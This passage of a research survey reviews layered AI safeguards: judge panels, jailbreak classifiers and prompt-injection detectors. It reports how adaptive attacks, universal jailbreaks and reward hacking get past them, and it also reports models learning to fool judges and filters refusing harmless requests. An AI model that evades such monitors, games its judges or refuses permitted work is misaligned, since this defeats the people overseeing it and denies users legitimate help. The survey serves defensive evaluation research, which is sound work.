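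Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested newer models in a different setting, where the layers checked an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent could carry them out. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were AI judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). Yang tested the layers on 560 actions that the system was supposed to block.

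| Layers | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the two judges' failures have a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies barely helped, since a DeepSeek judge's failures overlapped with the others' about as much as the Claude judges' failures did with one another's. On a measure similar to the effective number of judges, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to 1.9 to 2.1.

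Yang also compared adding the rules with adding a fourth judge to a panel of three. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that got past the trio. Across all four trios, the rules caught 86 of these actions and the remaining judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services later cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the trios had missed, so a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds.

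Those counts treat an action as missed if a layer only passed it to a human reviewer. If a referral counts as a catch, the advantage of the rules shrinks to 31 against 21. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. A developer should use the lower figure only if a person will review the referred actions.

The experiment did not test attacks adapted to the rules or the judges, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in an area they were not written for. On another research team's set of risky commands, the rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Combining rules with a language model looks better than combining two language models, but the near-perfect multiplication in the table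 may be specific to the actions tested.

### An attack on a complete pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues built filters around a chatbot and tested them on a set of severely harmful requests. A static attack succeeded on 0% of the requests, an attack aimed at the whole pipeline succeeded on 71%, and one developed on a stand-in pipeline succeeded on 33%.

The attacker in the 71% result could send requests and see which component blocked each one, but had no access to any component's weights. The 33% result is meant to represent an attacker who can't see which component responded. It may be too high, because the researchers chose the most promising candidate attacks by testing them on the target's individual filters. On the other hand, the test favored the defenders by letting their filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate.

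McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same, whichever component caused it. Response times can also reveal where a request stopped, so they suggest running all the layers even after one flags it. To make stand-in filters less useful to attackers, they recommend keeping the filters and closely related models private, which rules out releasing the weights or offering the same filter as a separate moderation service. Training the filters on private data, or starting from an unreleased model, should also help.

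Some of this advice has drawbacks. Running every layer on every request is less efficient than letting a lightweight filter handle most traffic, and identical refusals make it harder for honest users to find out what went wrong.

### Which combinations work

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is the broadest comparison of combinations of defences. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, which included guards that check the request, changes to the request or its instructions, and guards that check the reply. They discarded the combinations that most damaged ordinary answers, then tested the rest against five of the strongest attacks. They counted an attack as successful on a request if any attempt worked, with a limit of 5 to 80 attempts depending on the type of attack.

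Adding guards of the same kind brought diminishing returns. Among guards that check replies, Llama Guard alone cut attack success by 67% on average and WildGuard by 71%. Using both cut it by 84%, adding a third guard raised the cut to 87%, and adding a fourth raised it to 88%. Multiplying the four guards' separate miss rates gives an expected cut of about 97%, but the comparison is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks. Changing the request or the instructions cut attack success by at most 31%.

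Luo and Han recommend three combinations, which they chose using Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and then retested on two newer models with a mostly different set of harmful requests.

| Combination | Cut in attack success, older models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless requests refused, newer models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards on the request | 87% | 90% | 85% | 1.2% | None |
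| Two guards on the request, two on the reply | 95% | 92% | 96% | 7–8% | 0.5 seconds |
| The same, with a safety reminder and a third guard on the reply | 97% | 100% | 96% | 8% | 2.2 seconds |

The harmless requests came from XSTest, whose questions sound dangerous, and both newer models answered all of them when undefended. Refusing 8% is a real drawback, but it is far below the 83% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. The test sets and chatbots differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that developers can layer defenses without ruining a product if they check the effect on ordinary use before choosing the layers.

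The smallest combination may be the best choice for many products, because it provides most of the protection with about a fifth of the larger ones' memory and far fewer false refusals. For a developer worried about severe misuse, the number of attacks that still succeed is more relevant. On the older models, a 95% cut leaves less than half as many successful attacks as an 87% cut.

Luo and Han picked the five attacks for their success against undefended models and did not adapt them to any of the defences. Nasr and colleagues' objection to static tests therefore applies to the whole table. McKenzie and colleagues' filters had also scored perfectly against an attack that nobody had adapted to them. The table is a reasonable guide to which combinations stop known jailbreaks, but not to which would best resist an attacker who studies them.

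### Raising the attacker's cost

The best evidence that layers can slow down determined attackers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

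Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in the area. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

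The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system, whose refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded chatbot's and which used 23.7% more compute. In a test with automated jailbreak attempts, it blocked over 95%, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so these results don't show that any one system was both practical and resistant to human attackers. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran for a week in February 2025, four teams passed all eight levels, and one of those teams used a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

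Later testing found that separate classifiers for requests and replies missed some exchanges that were plainly harmful as a whole, because each part looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply alongside the request, then looked for versions that needed less computation. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack method drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

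| Version | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the first version | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

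In the last version, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions in the required detail.

The new system clearly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain. Testing found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four, so the difference could be luck. The test questions, the rewards and the protected chatbot also changed between versions. A safer conclusion is that the new system is at least roughly as robust as the old one at a small fraction of the cost.

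A low refusal rate is much easier to achieve on ordinary traffic than on XSTest, because most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons. A biology student whose questions come close to the forbidden area could be refused far more often than one time in 2,000.

Cunningham and colleagues also give direct evidence that different kinds of defensive layers can complement each other. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. On Vicuna, the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked none of the prompts that the genetic search had tailored to them. However, each of those probes read only one layer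 of a small model, while Anthropic's reads every layer of a much larger one. The attacks also differed, since nobody had designed the recorded ones to fool the probe.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the chatbot's answers worse, which matters to an attacker who needs reliable instructions. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, with and without two of the methods that had beaten the first version. It answered 74% correctly without them, 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

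Some failures came from outside the classifiers. In the first programme, a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, so one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Testers therefore need to attack the same system that users will have, including the code that connects its parts.

Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, eventually broke every system they tried, although the time they needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours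 of human effort may therefore become a poor measure of how difficult an attack is, since an attacker with such a tool mainly needs computing time and queries.

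## Testing panels used as a training reward

Using a panel's scores as a training reward puts the panel under more pressure than most attacks do. The model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge approves some wrong answers, training reinforces those too, so the model learns to exploit the judge's errors much as an attacker would, although nobody instructs it to. Researchers call this reward hacking when the judge's scores rise while real quality stalls or falls. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues reported, for example, a model learned to announce solutions without giving any.

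Training can target the panel's combined verdict, whereas the genetic search in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment targeted one judge at a time. The habits the model learns also work on new questions. But most of these experiments use mathematics or trivia, where researchers can check the answers, and measure how often judges approve wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

### Ensembles of reward models

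Before developers used chat models as judges, they trained reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement.

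When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither using the panel's lowest score nor penalizing disagreement among its members led to reward hacking. Using the mean score did lead to it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty each reduced reward hacking, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

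Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preference data and reached less optimistic conclusions. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The summaries these ensembles picked beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

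Some reward hacks got high scores from every member of the panel. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human-rated data. Training for good summaries doubled the length of the summaries, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model towards answers unlike those in the reward models' training data, and that the reward models all make the same mistake on such answers.

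*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble of $n$ members with unbiased errors approaches the ideal outcome, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It also proves that if the members share a bias, adding more of them only brings the model closer to what that bias rewards.

Recent gains have also been modest. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems, ensembles of five picked a correct answer from 32 candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean.

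### Training against one judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested chat models as judges. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Zhou suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy near 21% and left many wrong answers to train on. Zhou then had the same model judge the answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained it to prefer answers it had accepted to ones it had rejected.

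Each round used four answers to each of 128 questions, so two rounds took only about a thousand verdicts. Afterwards, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 new questions against the correct answers. Neither the model nor the judge had access to this check.

Over three runs with different random seeds, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between it and the judge's pass rate did not widen, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training method. The wrong answers that passed were neat and slightly shorter than before, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

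The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on three quantities. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

The gap can therefore never exceed $1-a$. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 0.086, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A small gap may just mean that the model is rarely wrong, so $f$ is a better measure for testing a filter.

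Training doesn't always find the judge's weakness. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, and the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs but not in the other two. A single run without a clear rise is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Panels before and after training

Zhou next gave the Qwen model's answers to judges that had not been used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

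| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all approve | 43.8% | 55.2% |

This was the panel's best run. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 43.6% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, so its average after training in the other two runs must have been about 70%.

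Even in its best run, the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. The judges already shared many of their errors before training, and training mostly made each judge more likely to err. After training, the panel accepted 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

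Zhou then used the panel itself as the reward, again requiring all three judges to approve an answer. Over three runs on a smaller set of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the trained model and one of the panel's judges, so its result doesn't show how a judge from a family outside the panel would have done.

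Adding judges doesn't seem to have made the reward harder to exploit. When Zhou trained the model against Llama alone, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.40 ± 0.09. For the panel, the formula above gives a gap of about 0.45 with accuracy at its untrained level of 30.5%.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same weakness in a panel that averaged the scores of four judges from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The researchers let the model being trained reason, and its accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the panel's score kept rising, as the model rediscovered stock arguments that most of the judges endorsed. A panel can therefore be a useful reward for a while, but a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

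Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". A strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of this kind that they had known before. With single judges, the overall refusal rate was no higher than with an equally strict random grader, so only a breakdown by topic revealed the loss.

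Yue and Vance also found that when a judge rewards a particular wrong answer, the model mostly memorises it for that one question. When the judge rewards a form of answer, such as a long one, the model also uses that form on new questions. The errors in Zhou's experiment appeared on new questions, so the model had probably learned to sound convincing more than it had learned particular answers.

### Why counting approvals is not enough

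Zhou argues that no rule which only adds up approvals can solve this problem. Suppose every wrong answer has some level of plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Suppose also that for answers equally plausible, the judges err independently. The panel may use any rule under which an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection, and which accepts an answer that all the judges approve. Majority votes, vetoes and weighted votes all qualify. The panel's probability of accepting the answer, $h(s)$, then satisfies

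$$h(s) \geq q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_N(s)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that all $N$ judges approve, in which case the panel must accept. Making an answer more plausible can only add approvals, so $h(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises. If training finds answers so plausible that each of three judges accepts them 95% of the time, the panel accepts at least 86% of them, whatever rule it uses to combine their votes.

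Independence between judges has a limited effect when each judge rarely rejects such answers. If three judges each reject 5% of them, the panel still accepts at least 85%, even if a single objection is enough to reject an answer and the judges' objections never overlap.

The argument depends much more on all the judges responding to the same signal. It fails if a feature that makes one judge more likely to accept an answer makes another less likely to, because there may then be no wrong answer that they all accept. It also fails if one judge rarely accepts even the most plausible wrong answers, especially if that judge has a veto. Training must also be able to find wrong answers that the panel accepts, which a limited budget or a penalty for drifting from the original model may prevent.

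Zhou's measurements only partly support the assumption. All three judges accepted more wrong answers after training, and their verdicts on those answers were positively correlated (0.29 to 0.38). But Llama's rate rose by 9 points in the best run while Qwen3-4B's rose by 25, so the judges were not equally susceptible to whatever the model had learned. The proof also doesn't establish how long training takes to reach answers that every judge accepts. A panel might delay that point, but the experiments didn't measure by how much.

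The proof doesn't cover a rule that rejects some unanimously approved answers. But such a rule would also have to reject many right answers, since those tend to be approved unanimously too, and the approvals don't contain enough information to distinguish them from wrong answers.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

A judge can get such information by solving the problem itself. Zhou first told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the trained model's answer only if the two matched. This reduced false approvals to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the trained model's answer throughout. Under the same procedure, Llama accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

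A judge that solves a problem independently approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false approval rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% for Qwen3-4B. Under the recompute instruction, the false approval rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge must have relied heavily on the answer it was shown when working out its own.

The 0.012 comes from a set of 128 questions and amounts to about one wrong answer. A larger test, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the other model's answer, gave nearly the same result. The judge approved about 1% of more than a thousand wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

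The trained model had also learned its errors against an ordinary judge, so the 0.012 result applies to a static attack. In a harder test, Zhou retrained the model with the judge's verdict as the reward, but only in the version that hides the model's answer from the judge. The judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. Nobody has reported the same test for the version in which the judge can read the answer before committing. In that version, a model might learn to write text that influences what the judge commits to, and a hidden instruction could do the same, so hiding the answer is the safer design.

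Having a judge commit to its own solution before grading requires that it can solve the task and compare its answer with the one it is grading. School mathematics meets both conditions, but programming meets them less well because two correct programs can look completely different. In one of Zhou's experiments, the judge Qwen3-8B helped select among 16 programs for each problem. The share of selected programs it approved exceeded the share that passed their tests by 0.378. Committing to its own solution first cut this gap to 0.227. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which got most of the problems wrong, committing first raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

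The best defence in these experiments relies on working out a solution in advance. Marking an essay or deciding whether a reply is harmful has no such solution, so the defence isn't yet available for the task that most safety filters perform. A safety judge could perhaps read only the request and list what a harmful reply would contain, then check the actual reply against that list. Zhou leaves such pre-written scoring criteria to future work.

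### When the judge can't solve the task

Other remedies rely less on the judge. Rentschler and Roberts gave their single judge the correct answer on 1% of the training questions, which largely prevented the late collapse in accuracy. A developer who can afford a few hundred expert labels may therefore gain more from mixing them into the reward than from adding another judge. Rentschler and Roberts tested the method only on mathematics, where experts' labels are rarely disputed.

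Another option is to train a critic to argue against the model's answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Averaging eight verdicts from this judge did not stop the model from exploiting it. They then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

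Unlike another vote, a critic gives the judge new information about the answer. But the critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also cut short some useful explanations.

Developers can also let simple mechanical checks overrule the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken version as a result. A check that the output contains ratings would have caught this. In Wahi's later design,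 a failed mechanical check always overrides a judge's approval.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found large differences between judges, although Zhou's results could suggest that it hardly matters which judges a panel contains. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, each against one fixed judge at a time. The reward was the judge's confidence that an answer was correct, and each run lasted at least 150 steps, with 64 answers per step.

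To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculates how much of the remaining room for error the training used up:

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Here $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training, and $f$ is the share it accepted later. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to 60% has an $h$ of 0.5. The table gives results for the smaller of the two trained models, averaged over steps 101 to 150.

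| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted later | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

Within each family, the larger judge held up better, but the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had very different results by the end. The initial error rate was a poor predictor, since Llama and OLMo started with almost the same rate. Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training tended to hold up better (a correlation of −0.69), but with only 12 combinations of model and judge, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

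Wang then tested some of the learned errors on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been the judge in those runs. Errors learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, with an $h$ of 0.05 for one trained model and −0.18 for the other, meaning that Llama accepted fewer of the second model's wrong answers than before. Errors learned against the two stronger Qwen judges transferred in part, with values from 0.07 to 0.36, though some of these were inflated because the checking program had misread correct answers.

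The two studies are closer than their summaries suggest, even though Wang's result seems to contradict Zhou's shared blind spot. On Wang's measure, Llama's rise from 48.0% to 56.8% in Zhou's best run is an $h$ of 0.17, well within Wang's range. Gemma's $h$ is 0.65 and the training judge's is 0.73. In both studies, therefore, errors learned against a Qwen judge carried over only weakly to a Llama judge. Zhou's figures for the panel are alarming partly because its error rate was already high before training and because two of its three members offered almost no resistance afterwards.

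Together, the experiments support using a judge from another model family as a monitor, without including it in the reward. If the monitor starts rejecting answers that the training judge accepts, something has probably gone wrong. Continued approval is only weak reassurance, particularly when the training judge is strong. The monitor loses much of its value once developers add it to the reward, because training then also optimizes for its approval.

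The two studies also suggest that replacing a weak judge can help more than adding another. Replacing a Qwen2.5-3B judge with Qwen2.5-7B cut the share of wrong answers accepted after training from 86% to 47%, while Zhou's three-family panel did no better as a reward than Llama alone. Neither study trained the same model against both a panel and the panel's best member with an equal budget, which would be a more direct test. Wang did not test panels or judges that commit to an answer first.

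## Attacking the whole system and reporting the result

Training against a panel's combined verdict produces answers that get past all the judges at once. Someone who can query a finished system can search in much the same way for a single text that gets through. Robustness testers should therefore attack the whole system, with full knowledge of its design and enough time to learn from failed attempts. Researchers who study image classifiers reached this conclusion years earlier, partly by breaking defences that combined several models.

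### Lessons from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017, many defences against such images had failed. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could combine to form a strong one. They attacked three combinations, with access to the model's weights and knowledge of the defence.

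The first, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. It flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attacks that ignored the defence, but He and colleagues beat it on every image they tried. They had to change images of handwritten digits 23% more than they did to beat the colour reduction alone, but they had to change colour photographs less. An image that beats the combination will almost always beat the colour reduction too, so their search against the colour reduction alone must have missed much better attacks, which made that component look stronger than it was.

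Fooling the second combination, a general classifier with a set of specialists, required 81% more change to the image than fooling a single classifier. The third combination flagged an image if any of three separately designed detectors did, and fooling it required 60% more change than with no defence. Attacks built for one of these detectors often fooled another, but the rates varied widely. One detector missed 92% and 96% of the attacks built for the other two, while attacks built for it fooled those two only 21% and 18% of the time.

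He et al. concluded that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. Attackers usually had to make larger changes to the input to defeat a combination, but the conclusion rests on those changes still being too small for a person to notice. Tests of judges that read text can't use this standard, because the attacker can write anything. They have to measure the difficulty of an attack by the queries or hours of work it takes, or by how much it lowers the quality of the answer. Meng, Su et al. disputed He et al.'s conclusion in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, reporting that many diverse weak defences can form an effective ensemble.

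By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test that their developers called adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen of these defences and got past them all with well-known techniques. Three were ensembles. One trained its members on different tasks so that attacks would not transfer between them, and its accuracy under attack fell from the reported 57% to under 5%. Another took a majority vote of three models that computed at different numerical precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

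The third ensemble's developers trained its members to disagree and reported 48% accuracy under attack. The next table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack.

| Improvement to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (the published test, with 10 steps) | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries at each image | 7% |
| A different kind of search on the remaining images | 5% |
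| Several more tries with that search | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps did not help, so a tester who only added steps would have seen the results level off and reported 10%. Restarting the attack and using a different kind of search removed the remaining 10%. The published test used many attacks, but several were near copies of one another, so they tended to fail together.

### Twelve defences for language models

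Nasr and colleagues repeated this exercise for language models in October 2025, attacking 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences added protective instructions, trained the model on known attacks, used separate detectors, or relied on a check the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

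The four detectors are the most similar of these to the judges in a panel. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios in which hidden instructions are meant to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. The search for a successful attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and its feedback included the detector's confidence score. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

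| Detector | Success of a static attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never succeeded, even with no detector, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who put any detector in front of GPT-5 Mini and ran only the static attack could have reported a perfect score even if the detector did nothing.

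The paper's main text states that the attacks still worked when several guardrails were combined, but neither the text nor the appendix gives a success rate for two detectors together. The appendix does pair each of the four detectors with Llama-3.3-70B and with MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection. Switching to the trained version changed the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. With PIGuard, for example, the search succeeded 61% of the time against the ordinary model and 64% against the trained one. The trained model therefore added almost no protection, but these results don't show how much a second detector would have added.

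Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search.

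### Later tests and defences that held up

Work published in 2026 mostly confirms that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, though the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) recorded the success rate of the strongest attack against each of several defences. On one small model, the average across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, it was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks.

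An adaptive test by a defence's own developers can also be too weak. JBShield flags a prompt when a model's internal activations show both harmful content and signs of a jailbreak. Its developers tested it against an attack modified to disturb both signals, and reported that the attack never succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a different attack that hid only the signal of harmful content and also weakened the model's tendency to refuse. It succeeded 46% of the time on average and up to 53%. They then built a replacement defence that compares activations across several layers, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but the same people designed both the defence and the attack, as with JBShield.

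*SelfGrader* (2026) is another guardrail that stayed stable in its developers' tests, including against attacks that used the guardrail's own feedback. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) is closer to the systems discussed here because it both protects the prompt and checks the response. Its attacker had ten attempts at each request. There were 664 successful attacks across three defences combined and 366 with no defence. That is an average of 221 per defence, which is 40% fewer than with no defence if every defence faced the same requests. Ten attempts is a small number, so a more persistent attacker might narrow the gap.

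The strongest results come from defences that don't depend on a model detecting the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a program can check for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful content in general.

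The design in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) prevents injected text from authorising actions, and no adaptive attacker got around this. It was less reliable at stopping the model from following injected instructions in its answers, with a success rate of 94% against static attacks and 87% against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that these defences work for only a limited set of tasks.

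None of these defences is a panel of AI judges. Maloyan and Namiot ran the main experiment on panels under attack, but their search targeted one judge at a time. So outside training, it is still largely untested how well panels resist an attack on their combined verdict.

### How to run the test

The tester starts by writing down the claim, which should specify the harm, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and the false refusal rate the developer is willing to accept. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example for systems that check an agent's actions. Its protocol specifies the test set and the measurements, and assumes that the attacker knows the policy. It also states in advance what a high or low success rate would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

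The attacker should know which judges the system uses, their instructions and the voting rule. Keeping these details secret may add some protection, but it is unreliable. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and checks whether it takes the same actions. A search run without any knowledge of this defence succeeded 76% of the time on one model, and a search run with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

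The attack then has to run against the complete system, and it succeeds only if the system lets the text through and the attacker gets what they wanted. Tests of separate components don't measure this, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's three quantities for layered safeguards show. McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline stopped every static attack but failed on 71% of requests when they attacked it as a whole.

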